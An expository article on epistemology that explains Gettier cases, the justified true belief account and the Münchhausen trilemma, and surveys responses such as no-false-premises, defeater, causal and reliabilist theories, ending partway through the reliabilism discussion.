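# Gettier cases and the Münchhausen trilemma as tests of justified belief, and how people judge them

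## Knowledge, justification and the two tests

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Two of its best-known problems concern justified belief. The first comes from the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described two imaginary situations in which a man has a justified true belief that seems not to be knowledge. Philosophers now call any such story a Gettier case. The second is the Münchhausen trilemma, an ancient Greek sceptical argument that got its modern name from the German philosopher Hans Albert. According to the trilemma, every attempt to justify a belief goes on forever, returns to its starting point or stops at something unsupported.

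### Knowing and believing

Knowledge here means knowing that something is true, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. Knowing Alyssa herself, or knowing how to ride a bicycle, may be a different kind of knowledge.

A belief must be true to count as knowledge. Many people felt sure in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the US presidential election, and some would have said they knew it. Most epistemologists treat such claims as exaggeration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). Truth in this sense does not depend on whether anyone can discover it. For example, a tossed coin has landed heads or tails even if nobody ever looks at it.

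Knowing something also seems to require believing it, in the sense of being settled on it and not just thinking it fairly likely, though this is a little more open to dispute. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man in a history quiz who correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 but thinks he is guessing. The man gets most of the other questions right too, so he evidently learned the dates once. Radford concluded that the man knows the date without believing it, and later experiments suggest that many ordinary speakers react as he did. Defenders of the belief requirement can answer that the man believes it tacitly, or that he does not really know it.

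### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for something is one that must be met for it to hold, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Shaffer's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that being an unmarried male is necessary for being a bachelor. It is not sufficient, because a baby boy is an unmarried male and nobody would call him a bachelor. This one counterexample refutes the claim that every unmarried male is a bachelor, however many unmarried males are bachelors.

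Someone who wants to save the definition can add a condition, such as being an adult, or insist that the baby is a bachelor. The baby is not a counterexample to the claim that being unmarried and male is necessary for being a bachelor, since every bachelor is still both.

An account of what knowledge is should hold in every possible situation, including those that never happen. An invented story can therefore be a counterexample, as long as it is possible. This is why so much of the argument about knowledge uses short, unusual stories.

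### The justified true belief account

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out the view he meant to attack in roughly this form. A person, S, knows a proposition, P, if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

This is the justified true belief account, or JTB account. The phrase "if and only if" means that each condition is necessary for knowledge and that the three together are sufficient. Gettier denied only that they are sufficient. He thought the same argument would work against Roderick Chisholm's variant, which required "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer's, which required "the right to be sure".

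Scholars disagree about how old the account is. Chapman's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* describes it as almost universally accepted since Plato's *Theaetetus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on knowledge calls that history a convenient fiction and holds that the account's twentieth-century attackers were the first to state it. Gettier wrote only, in a footnote, that Plato "seems to be considering" such a definition in one place and perhaps accepts it in another. The argument against the account does not depend on which history is correct.

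The third condition, justification, is meant to rule out lucky guesses. In Chapman's example, Max has no idea where his tennis racquet is, guesses that it is in the closet, and happens to be right. His belief is true, but he did not know. Plato has a more troubling example, in which a lawyer uses verbal trickery to lead a jury to a conclusion that happens to be correct. The jurors are not guessing, but what persuaded them had too little to do with the facts. Requiring justification excludes both cases. Gettier's stories are troubling because the person has good reasons for a belief that is still true only by luck.

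A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria will probably count the students who answer "Vienna", without checking their reasons. Some philosophers conclude that "know" has a second, lightweight sense that requires only true belief, while others consider this use loose speech. Either way, it complicates any study of how people use the word, because a person who says that the character in a story "knows" something may mean only that the character is right.

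### Having a justification and basing a belief on it

"Justified" has two senses that are easy to confuse. John Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* distinguishes them with two jurors who have followed the same trial closely and have the same excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. Both believe he is guilty, Miss Knowit because of the evidence and Miss Not because he looks suspicious. Both have a justification for the belief, but only Miss Knowit bases her belief on it, and only she knows that he is guilty.

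Philosophers call having good enough reasons to believe something "propositional justification", and properly basing a belief on such reasons "doxastic justification". Silva and Oliveira point out in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* that a person can have the first without holding the belief. Someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has good reason to think he is home, even if they never consider the question. Philosophers normally read the JTB account as requiring doxastic justification.

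On causal theories, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason brings about or sustains the belief. On rival theories, the believer has to think the reason is a good one, and some philosophers require both. Turri argues that on any account of basing, basing a belief on good reasons is not enough to justify it. In his example, Miss Improper reasons from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, as a sensible juror would, but she takes these facts to point to guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. She bases her belief on good evidence but is not justified in holding it, because she handles the evidence badly. The example is persuasive, though Silva and Oliveira note that her belief may be unjustified because she has, or ought to have, evidence that tea leaves are unreliable.

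The distinction also bears on the trilemma. A person may have reasons available for a belief, and further reasons for those reasons, without ever having gone through them. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons can justify the belief.

### Fallibilism and the deduction principle

Gettier's argument depends on two assumptions, both of which he stated before presenting his cases. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. This follows from fallibilism about justification, the view that grounds can justify a belief without guaranteeing its truth. Most fallibilists say the same of knowledge. Adam Leite, in *Fallibilism*, defines the position as the view that people can sometimes know something on grounds they might equally have had if it were false.

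The view that a belief can be justified without being guaranteed true is popular because very few beliefs would count as justified otherwise. People ordinarily know who the president is, even though their evidence does not rule out that the president died in the past five minutes. Most scientific conclusions also go beyond what the data entail.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines fallibilism more strongly than some writers do, as the thesis that no belief, even one in simple arithmetic, can have conclusive justification. Fallibilism does not mean that people can know falsehoods or that all beliefs are false. Gettier needed only the weaker claim that some justified beliefs are false, because if justification does not guarantee truth, a justified belief can be true by luck.

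His second assumption is that justification carries over by deduction. If someone is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and the person deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then the person is justified in believing Q. Epistemologists call such principles closure principles. Not every property carries over this way. It might be surprising that Tomás is taller than his father, but it isn't surprising that he is taller than someone, even though this follows. The person must actually perform the deduction because every proposition entails every truth of logic, and many of those truths are too complicated for anyone to follow, let alone be justified in believing.

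Probability gives some support to the principle and also marks a limit to it. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every situation in which P is true, so

Pr(Q) ≥ Pr(P).

If a belief is justified when its probability on the evidence is above some threshold, then a conclusion deduced from one justified premise is always justified too. A conclusion deduced from many justified premises may not be, because small risks add up. Twenty independent claims, each 95 per cent probable, have only about a 36 per cent chance of all being true. An author may therefore be justified in believing each sentence of a long book but not that the whole book is free of error. Marc Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, describes accounts that avoid this result by giving up the link between justification and probability. On Martin Smith's account, for instance, evidence justifies a belief when, given that evidence,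 the belief's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth.

Some philosophers reject closure even for single premises. In Fred Dretske's example, a visitor to a zoo sees zebras. If the animals are zebras, they cannot be mules painted to look like zebras. But the visitor's evidence is how the animals look, and painted mules would look the same. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows that the animals are zebras but does not know that they are not painted mules. A defender of closure can reply that it does not require the same evidence to support both beliefs.

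This dispute does little to weaken Gettier's argument, because his inferences are short and each starts from a single proposition. One goes from "P" to "P or Q", and Alspector-Kelly notes that Dretske and Robert Nozick, the two most influential critics of closure for knowledge, both accepted that step. Anyone who wants to avoid Gettier's conclusion by denying that justification carries over through such inferences would have to reject very ordinary reasoning.

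### What each test targets

Philosophers use Gettier cases to test whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge, so they grant that the person in the story is justified. The Münchhausen trilemma challenges that assumption by raising doubt about whether anyone is justified in believing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* gives the argument's conclusion as "There are no justified beliefs."

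Santiago Echeverri observes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that if knowledge requires reasons, then doubt about whether people have reasons leads to doubt about whether they have knowledge. Doubt about whether they have knowledge need not lead to doubt about their reasons, because a person can have good reasons and still lack knowledge, as the man in Gettier's stories does.

If the trilemma showed that no possible believer could be justified in anything, it would in a sense remove Gettier's problem. There could be no justified true beliefs, and so none that fall short of knowledge. The claim that justified true belief is sufficient for knowledge would then be vacuously true.

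So an answer to one problem may leave the other unsolved. A philosopher might repair the JTB account by adding that the belief must not rest on any falsehood. Whether or not this handles Gettier's cases, it assumes that some beliefs are justified, which the trilemma puts in doubt. Foundationalists hold that chains of justification end in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs, perhaps because experience supports them directly. If they are right, that answers the trilemma, but a belief resting directly on experience can still be true by luck. Fallibilism does not settle the trilemma, because a chain of merely probable reasons, like a chain of proofs, must stop, loop or continue forever.

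### What different kinds of evidence can show

A single case can refute a claim of sufficiency, as the baby did, but only if the judgment about the case is correct. Few people would dispute the judgment about the baby. Judgments about Gettier cases are less secure, and Hetherington (2016) asks in *Gettier problem* whether the standard intuitions about these cases are as well justified as philosophers had assumed.

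The trilemma is a deductive argument. If it is valid, nobody can consistently accept all its premises and reject its conclusion, but its validity does not settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Echeverri argues that critics must find a premise to reject and cannot simply call the conclusion absurd. Results in probability theory can help with that. For example, a theorem might establish whether an endless chain of merely probable reasons can give a belief a definite probability, though mathematics does not settle whether a high probability amounts to justification.

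Experiments and surveys provide evidence about people's judgments. In a vignette experiment, researchers give participants short stories that ideally differ in only one respect, such as whether the character's belief is true by luck, and ask whether the character knows. If the answers differ and nothing else in the stories changed, that feature probably made the difference. A survey can establish how common a judgment is among groups such as philosophers or the general public, but it usually reveals much less about why people make it.

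Neither method shows directly that a judgment is right. How much it matters that most people share a judgment depends on what an account of knowledge is for. Some philosophers want to describe the concept that people express with the word "know", so they treat widely shared judgments almost as their data. Others compare their work to a chemist's work in finding out what a sample is made of. On that view, most people could be wrong about a Gettier case, much as they could be wrong about the composition of water.

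## The Gettier cases and how they are built

Gettier's paper is three pages long, and most of it is two stories about a man called Smith. In both, Smith believes something false on good evidence and deduces a conclusion from that belief. The conclusion is true, but for a reason he knows nothing about.

### The ten coins

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith therefore believes that Jones has ten coins in his pocket and will get the job. He deduces from this that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

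In fact, unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is therefore true, but Gettier considered it clear that Smith does not know it, because Smith's own coins make it true and he based his belief on a count of Jones's.

Unlike the other case, this one works only if "the man who will get the job" means whoever gets the job. If Smith uses the phrase to mean Jones, his belief is about Jones and is false, so there is no lucky true belief to explain.

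### Brown in Barcelona

Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift while driving a Ford. Smith has another friend, Brown, but doesn't know where he is. Smith picks Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk at random and, for each place, forms the belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is there. Such a statement is true if at least one half is true, so all three beliefs follow from the claim that Jones owns a Ford, and Smith sees that they do.

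But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car. By sheer coincidence, Brown is in Barcelona.

| Smith's belief | What justifies it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones will get the job and has ten coins | The president's assurance and Smith's count | No, Smith will get the job |
| The man who will get the job has ten coins | Deduction from the belief above | Yes, because of Smith's own coins |
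| Jones owns a Ford | Jones's past cars and the Ford he is driving | No, the car is a rental |
| Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston | Deduction from "Jones owns a Ford" | No |
| Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona | The same deduction | Yes, because Brown is there |
| Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Brest-Litovsk | The same deduction | No |

Smith has the same reasons to believe that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona as to believe that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston. A fallibilist cannot object to that alone. The trouble is that all of Smith's evidence is about Jones's car, which has nothing to do with why the Barcelona belief is true.

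Turri (2014), in *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases*, objects to how Gettier tells this story. Smith has no reason to think about Brest-Litovsk, and Gettier includes his own verdict, that Smith does not know, in the description of the case. Turri compares this to an experimenter nudging subjects towards the expected answer. The criticism of the wording is fair, but more natural stories with the same structure are easy to write.

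### Where the two assumptions come in

Gettier's cases depend on fallibilism because in each one Smith starts from a justified belief that is false. If justification guaranteed truth, Smith could not be justified in believing that Jones will get the job or that Jones owns a Ford. The conclusions he draws from those beliefs would then be unjustified too, and neither case would contain a justified true belief. Someone could therefore defend the JTB account against both cases this way, but only by giving up fallibilism.

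Gettier uses the deduction principle one step later. Someone who denies it can say that Smith is justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, but not in believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Denying the principle also saves the JTB account from Gettier's two stories, but not from stories in which nobody deduces anything.

In a well-known case of Chisholm's, a person sees a dog that looks like a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is a real sheep in another part of the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar story about James, who sees a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight. A real dog is hiding a few feet away, so James is right that there is a dog in the field. His belief seems to come from what he sees, without any inference. Cases like these still depend on fallibilism, because the look of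 a robot can justify a belief about a dog only if a justified belief can be false. They do not depend on the deduction principle, so giving up that principle would not rescue the JTB account.

### A recipe for Gettier cases

Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, points out that these stories combine two accidents, one of which cancels the other. Anyone can build a new case as follows:

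1. Start with a belief that has enough justification for knowledge.
2. Add some bad luck that makes the belief false but leaves the justification as strong as before.
3. Add some unrelated good luck that makes the belief true after all.

Suppose Lena gets a message from a reliable courier firm that her parcel is on her doorstep, with a photograph of a parcel by a green door like hers. She believes there is a parcel for her on her doorstep. But the driver went to the wrong street and left her parcel at a house with the same kind of door. Meanwhile, her sister, who knows nothing about the delivery, has just left a birthday parcel on Lena's step. Lena's belief is justified and true, yet she does not seem to know that a parcel is there. She would have known if the driver had found the right house, but after the driver's mistake, her belief is true only because her sister happened to visit.

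### Zagzebski's inescapability argument

Zagzebski argues that this recipe works against virtually any account on which knowledge is true belief plus something else, x, such as good evidence, a reliable way of forming beliefs, or properly working faculties. If x does not guarantee truth, a belief can have x and still be false. She attributes the error to bad luck, because if a regular feature of the situation caused it, the account could require the absence of that feature as part of x, and x would then guarantee truth.

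The next step is to change the story so that the belief is true for a reason unconnected with x. The person still has x and now has a true belief, but it could just as easily have been false, so it does not seem to be knowledge. True belief plus x is therefore not sufficient for knowledge.

One of Zagzebski's targets is Alvin Plantinga, who held roughly that a true belief is knowledge when it comes from properly working faculties that are designed to find the truth and are used in a suitable environment. She imagines Mary, who has good but imperfect eyesight. Mary looks into her dim living room from fifteen feet away, sees a man in her husband's usual chair, and believes that her husband is in the room. She has done this many times and has almost always been right. This time the man is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. Her husband is also in the room,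 on the other side, where she cannot see him. Nobody is trying to trick Mary, and her eyes are working as well as they usually do.

Her medical example is harder to explain away. A patient has all the symptoms of virus X, which match no other known virus, and very high levels of antibodies against it. His doctor concludes that he has virus X. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. But the patient has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect his symptoms or his blood test. Zagzebski maintains that the doctor's evidence is all true and that the justification for the diagnosis involves no false belief. A critic could reply that the doctor surely assumes virus X is causing the symptoms, which is false.

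According to Zagzebski, there are only two ways to avoid Gettier cases altogether:

- **Close the gap between justification and truth.** If only true beliefs can be justified, Lena and Mary are not justified, and neither are the Smiths of Gettier's stories. Knowledge is then simply justified belief, and the separate requirement of truth is redundant. Zagzebski notes that few philosophers have supported this view.
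- **Make the gap so wide that luck no longer matters.** Perhaps most justified scientific hypotheses have been false, and even the best available methods rarely lead to the truth. Someone who calls the rare successes knowledge already accepts that knowledge is largely luck, and so has no reason to deny that Smith knows.

Most philosophers want justification to be closely but imperfectly connected to truth. Zagzebski suggests they accept that true belief with this kind of justification will never be enough for knowledge, and add a separate condition to deal with luck. In her view, a justified belief need only be formed in a way that usually leads to the truth, but knowledge requires the person to reach the truth in the right way in the particular case.

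Zagzebski's recipe requires both a gap between x and truth and good luck that leaves x in place. Suppose a belief has x when it is justified and, if true, is true because of what justifies it. Lena's belief is false before her sister's visit, but it has x because the second requirement applies only to true beliefs. After the visit her belief is true, but not because of anything the courier firm told her, so it no longer has x. The recipe therefore fails even though this x does not guarantee truth. Zagzebski's argument works only against accounts on which a belief can have x regardless of why it is true. These include the accounts of evidence, reliability and proper functioning that she had in mind.

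### The stopped clock, and Nogot and Havit

Bertrand Russell described a person who looks at a stopped clock at the moment when it happens to show the correct time. The person forms a true belief about the time but does not know the time. Russell does not mention justification in this description, but the example becomes a Gettier case if the clock has kept good time for years and the person has no reason to think it has stopped. The person seems to rely on the false belief that the clock is working.

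Lehrer's *Knowledge, Truth and Evidence* (1965) gives another standard story. Nogot, a man who has been honest and reliable in the past, steps out of a new Ford, says that he has just bought it, and produces a certificate of ownership. His colleague concludes that Nogot owns a Ford, and therefore that someone in the office owns one. Nogot is lying. Another man in the office, Havit, does own a Ford, but the colleague has no evidence of this.

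As Turri complains, the colleague seems to have no reason to draw the second conclusion. Harvard's course handout *The Gettier Literature* (2007) supplies one. A local Ford dealer is running a lottery for people who work in the same office as a Ford owner, and the colleague wants to know whether he can enter.

Gilbert Harman, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, attributes the problem to a missing causal connection. In his version, the evidence is explained by Nogot's having once owned a Ford, but someone in the group owns a Ford now because Havit does, and Havit's car played no part in producing the evidence. The same explanation fits Smith's coins and Lena's parcel, but not the fake barns.

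### The fake barns

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) tells a story devised by Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming what they see: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. He has excellent eyesight, the barn is in full view, and he has time to look at it. Goldman expected most people to agree that Henry knows it is a barn.

Goldman then added that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not come across any of them, and the building he is looking at is a real barn. But if a fake had stood in its place, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman thought people would now be strongly inclined to say that Henry does not know the building is a barn.

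The JTB account cannot explain this change, because Henry has the same true belief and the same evidence in both versions. The causal theory that Goldman had defended in 1967 cannot explain it either, because in both versions the barn causes Henry's belief in the normal way, by being seen. Goldman's explanation was that Henry cannot tell the actual situation apart from a relevant alternative in which the building is a fake.

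Henry looks at a barn and believes that it is a barn, without inferring this from anything false. Smith, by contrast, reasons from a false belief about Jones, and the colleague reasons from a false belief about Nogot. James, with his robot dog, arguably makes no inference either, but he is looking at the wrong thing. Henry is looking at the object that makes his belief true, and nothing interferes with his seeing it. He is lucky only in that he looked at this building and not at one of the fakes nearby.

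Zagzebski still counts this as two accidents. Henry is unlucky that his normally reliable eyesight is unreliable in this district, and lucky that he is looking at a real barn. This is a reasonable way to fit the story into her pattern, though the bad luck never leads Henry into a mistake.

The story also leaves it unclear how close the fakes have to be. Goldman asked whether they would matter if they were all in Sweden, or if a single fake had once existed there but no longer did. It would be odd to say that a fake in Sweden prevents Henry from knowing what he sees, but there is no obvious distance at which fakes start to matter. For these reasons, the fake barns are weaker evidence against the JTB account than the sheep or the ten coins.

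### Earlier cases

Philosophers had been telling stories like these for more than a thousand years before Gettier. Around 770 CE, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described people looking for water on a hot day who think they see it, but it is a mirage. When they reach the spot, they find water under a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the story from the scholar Georges Dreyfus and treats it as a counterexample to the JTB account.

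Jennifer Nagel explains in The Brains Blog's *Gettier cases revisited* that Dharmottara was arguing against a different view, that knowledge is the state of mind that underlies successful action. The thirsty travellers find water, so they act successfully, but they did not know it was there.

Jonathan Stoltz doubts that this should be called a Gettier case, because Dharmottara thought justification guarantees truth and so would not have accepted that the travellers were justified. Nagel replies that philosophers can use such a case against other people's theories without sharing their assumptions. If the mirage was realistic and the travellers had no reason for suspicion, a fallibilist should say their belief was justified, which is enough to make the story a Gettier case in the modern sense.

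In the fourteenth century, the Italian philosopher Peter of Mantua imagined someone who sees Plato running nearby, takes him for Socrates, and so believes that Socrates is running. Socrates is indeed running, but in Rome.

The philosophers of Nyāya, a classical Indian school, discussed many cases of accidentally true judgments. In one, a man mistakes mist on a hill for smoke and infers that there is a fire there, and there happens to be one. In another, a speaker tries to deceive a listener by saying that there is a pot in the next room. The speaker thinks this is false, but it is true, and the listener believes it. Das (2021), in *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck*, argues that early Nyāya philosophers did not count such judgments as knowledge, since they held that the causes of knowledge could never produce an error. On Das's reading, the fourteenth-century philosopher Gaṅgeśa did count them as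 knowledge, although other scholars interpret him differently on cases of testimony.

Gaṅgeśa's verdict does not directly contradict Gettier's, because the Nyāya term *pramā* refers to a conscious event of learning something, while a person can know many things without thinking about them. Still, Das's reading suggests that a careful philosopher could consider such a case and not treat the luck as disqualifying.

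### Was the JTB account ever orthodox?

Turri rejects the conventional story, in which Gettier refuted a long-accepted definition of knowledge, as a myth for which he knows of no evidence.

In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the period thought that knowledge was not a kind of belief. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson wrote that "the man who knows does not believe at all what he knows". A. D. Woozley, who rejected this view, still called it the traditional one in 1949.

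Verhaegh traces definitions like the one Gettier attacked to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Ayer proposed one in a 1947 lecture, and Woozley listed similar conditions two years later. In 1952 Gilbert Ryle wrote that there was "quite a vogue nowadays" for defining knowledge as true belief with reasons.

At the same time, philosophers were developing the method of testing such definitions with invented stories. Norman Malcolm imagined friends deciding whether to walk in a gorge that might be dry. One says he knows there will be water, because he saw plenty of it that morning. Malcolm thought the others would say that he knew if they found water, but that he only believed it if the gorge was dry, although his evidence was the same in both cases. Malcolm ran the graduate programme at Cornell when Gettier was a student there, and Gettier credited him with a "dominant influence" on his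 development as a philosopher.

Plato also gives little support to the conventional story. Dutilh Novaes (2022), in *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation*, notes that the *Theaetetus* considers the proposal that knowledge is true belief with an "account". Socrates rejects three explanations of what an account might be, and the dialogue ends without a definition of knowledge.

Verhaegh adds that scholars in the early twentieth century usually took Plato to hold that knowledge and belief are entirely different. Some began to read him as favouring something like the JTB account only in the mid-1950s. By then philosophers were already defending such definitions, so the new reading may owe as much to their work as to Plato's text.

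Nine textbooks are a small sample, but Verhaegh also cites the historian Maria Rosa Antognazza, who reached a similar conclusion about earlier centuries. Gettier's first sentence supports them too, as it refers to attempts to define knowledge "in recent years". The evidence suggests that Gettier refuted a definition that had been popular for about fifteen years, and that later philosophers made it seem much older than it was.

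## Philosophical responses to the Gettier cases

Most philosophers who read Gettier agreed that Smith does not know and tried to repair the definition of knowledge. They usually kept justification, truth and belief and added a fourth condition that Smith fails to meet. Some instead replaced justification with something else, such as a causal link to the facts. A good condition has to exclude the Gettier cases without excluding ordinary knowledge, and most proposals have trouble with one or the other. A smaller group of philosophers did not try to repair the definition, because they think either that knowledge has no definition of this kind or that Smith may know after all.

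### No false premises

Smith reasons from a falsehood, that Jones will get the job. The simplest repair therefore adds this condition to the JTB account:

S does not infer P from anything false.

In 1963, Michael Clark proposed that a belief counts as knowledge only if every ground in the chain behind it is true. This condition rules out Smith's belief in the ten-coins case, but not Henry's belief among the fake barns, because Henry sees a barn and infers nothing. Anyone who thinks Henry lacks knowledge therefore needs a further condition.

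The case of James and the robot dog is a bigger problem, since James doesn't seem to infer anything either, and almost nobody thinks he knows there is a dog in the field. Gilbert Harman's version can handle this case, because he thought people constantly make quick inferences without noticing, and that each intermediate conclusion must be true for the final belief to count as knowledge. James would infer "that is a dog" from how things look, which is false, and then infer from it that there is a dog in the field.

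Richard Feldman removed the false premise in another way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains. Suppose Smith never believes that Jones will get the job. He believes only that the president told him so, which is true, and infers his conclusion directly from that and the number of coins in Jones's pocket. His evidence is as good as before and all of it is true, but he still doesn't seem to know. One can answer that Smith tacitly assumes the president is right. But people tacitly assume many things, some of them false, and if any false assumption ruled out knowledge, there might not be much knowledge left.

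People sometimes seem to gain knowledge from a false premise. In an example of Ted Warfield's, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats and got counted twice. The speaker surely still knows that there are enough handouts.

Keith Lehrer's version of the condition can handle this because it excludes only falsehoods that the person could not give up without seriously weakening the evidence. The speaker could replace "53" with "about 50" and the evidence would be about as strong, but without his assumption about Jones, Smith has no reason to believe his conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the condition leaves it vague how much weakening is too much. That is true, but the answer is clear enough in these two examples. The fake barns remain a difficulty, unless Henry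 is also relying on a false assumption, such as that anything in the area that looks like a barn is one.

### No undefeated defeaters

Lehrer and Thomas Paxson tried a different approach in 1969, looking for truths missing from Smith's evidence. A defeater in this sense is a fact outside a person's perspective that prevents a justified true belief from counting as knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*. The person may be perfectly reasonable in their belief, but would lose their justification if they learned the fact.

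Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's “Knowledge: Undefeated JTB”*, goes through their definition in stages. Suppose some evidence, E, completely justifies S in believing P. Their first attempt was that a statement D defeats this justification if and only if:

1. D is true, and
2. E and D together do not completely justify S in believing P.

For Smith, D could be "Jones will not get the job". If he added that to his evidence, he would no longer have reason to think that the man who gets the job has ten coins.

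This definition is too strict, as the case of Tom Grabit shows. A professor sees Tom, a student, steal a book from the library. Tom's mother has said that the thief was his twin brother John, but she is a pathological liar and the professor has never heard of her statement. If he learned of the statement but not that she is a liar, he would have some reason to doubt that he saw Tom. But it would be strange if a lie he never heard took away his knowledge of what he saw.

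Lehrer and Paxson therefore added a third condition:

3. S is completely justified in believing that D is false.

Smith has good reason to think Jones will get the job, so the fact that Jones won't still defeats Smith's justification. The professor has no reason to believe anything about what Mrs Grabit said, so her statement no longer defeats the professor's justification.

There is a loophole. Suppose the professor has excellent but misleading evidence that he was born in Miami. Then take the statement "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said that John did it". It is true, the professor is justified in thinking it false because of its first half, and its second half damages his evidence. Lehrer and Paxson closed the loophole with a fourth condition:

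4. If any logical consequence of D would also spoil the justification, S is completely justified in believing that consequence false too.

The combined statement is not a defeater, because it implies the part about Mrs Grabit, which the professor has no reason to think false.

On this account, whether Henry knows that he is looking at a barn depends on whether his belief is "basic", which for Lehrer and Paxson means that no other statement justifies it. Basic knowledge requires only completely justified true belief, so Henry knows if his belief is basic. If it rests on other evidence, he does not know, because "this district is full of fake barns" is a truth that he has every reason to think false. Lehrer and Paxson took no position on whether any knowledge is basic.

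Jack Crumley, whom Hauptli quotes, gives a harder case than Tom Grabit's. Guests watch a priest they know well perform their friends' wedding, unaware that the bishop has gone mad and falsely denounced the priest as a fraud. The guests seem to know that their friends are married, but the denunciation would give them reason to doubt it if they learned of it. The third condition may not help, because people who know a priest well are probably justified in believing that his bishop has not denounced him.

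The usual reply is that the denunciation is a misleading defeater, because another truth, that the bishop has gone mad, would restore the guests' original justification. But Smith would also be justified in his conclusion again if he learned two further truths, that he was getting the job himself and that he had ten coins. The defender has to answer that these truths would give Smith a new justification, not restore the old one. I think that is right, but it makes the connection between Smith's actual reasons and the facts more important than what he doesn't know.

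### Goldman's causal theory

In 1967 Alvin Goldman tried to say what that connection is:

S knows P if and only if the fact that P is causally connected in an appropriate way with S's believing P.

On Goldman's causal theory, Smith does not know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because Smith's own coins and coming appointment play no part in causing his belief. The theory also implies that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, which Goldman later came to think was a mistake.

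Goldman's causal theory also allows for knowledge when the fact and the belief share a cause, so people can know about the future. If a woman decides to go to town on Monday and tells a friend, her decision causes both the trip and the friend's belief that she will go. Mathematical knowledge is harder to explain causally, since most philosophers think numbers don't cause anything. Goldman limited his theory to knowledge of empirical facts, so knowing that 2 + 2 = 4 would need a different explanation.

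The word "appropriate" is important here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes the ten-coins story so that the president is about to give Smith the job, which prompts him, out of mischief, to tell Smith that Jones will get it. The jingling of coins in Smith's own pocket makes him think of coins and count Jones's. The facts that make Smith's belief true now help to cause it, but he still doesn't seem to know.

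Goldman's theory deals with this by requiring that anyone who reasons their way to a belief be right about the important links in the causal chain. Smith thinks the president was telling him about a decision to hire Jones, so he is wrong about an important link. But this condition has nearly the same effect as a ban on false premises.

### Process reliabilism

Reliabilists look at how a belief came about and ask how often beliefs formed in that way are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version, on which S knows P if and only if:

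1. P is true,
2. S believes P, and
3. a reliable cognitive process produced S's belief.

A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman defended reliability as an account of justification in 1979 and extended it to knowledge in 1986. One attraction of the account is that it explains how animals can have knowledge. It seems natural to say that a dog knows things, but odd to say that its beliefs are justified. If an animal inherited a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs, Dretske asked, what would it gain by also having a justification for relying on it?

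The simple version of reliabilism handles Gettier cases no better than the JTB account does. It implies that Smith knows, because believing what a company president says about an appointment, counting coins and making valid deductions are all normally reliable. It also implies that Henry knows, because his eyesight is reliable.

Goldman's 1976 explanation of the barn case amounts to a stronger requirement, that S knows that P only if S can tell the actual situation apart from every relevant alternative in which P is false. By this requirement Henry does not know, and neither does Smith, provided that his having nine coins is a relevant alternative.

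But there is no agreed rule for deciding which alternatives are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that to know by sight that a phone is an iPhone 6S, a person should be able to tell it from an iPhone 7. Perhaps the person need not be able to tell it from a Chinese copy.

Reliability raises a similar question, which epistemologists call the generality problem. Henry's belief can be accurately described as the product of looking at a large object in good light, which is very reliable, or of identifying barns by their fronts in a district full of fakes, which is unreliable. Some reliabilists would use psychology to decide which process was at work. That would probably favour the broad description, because Henry's visual system works the same way in every district, and his belief would then count as knowledge.

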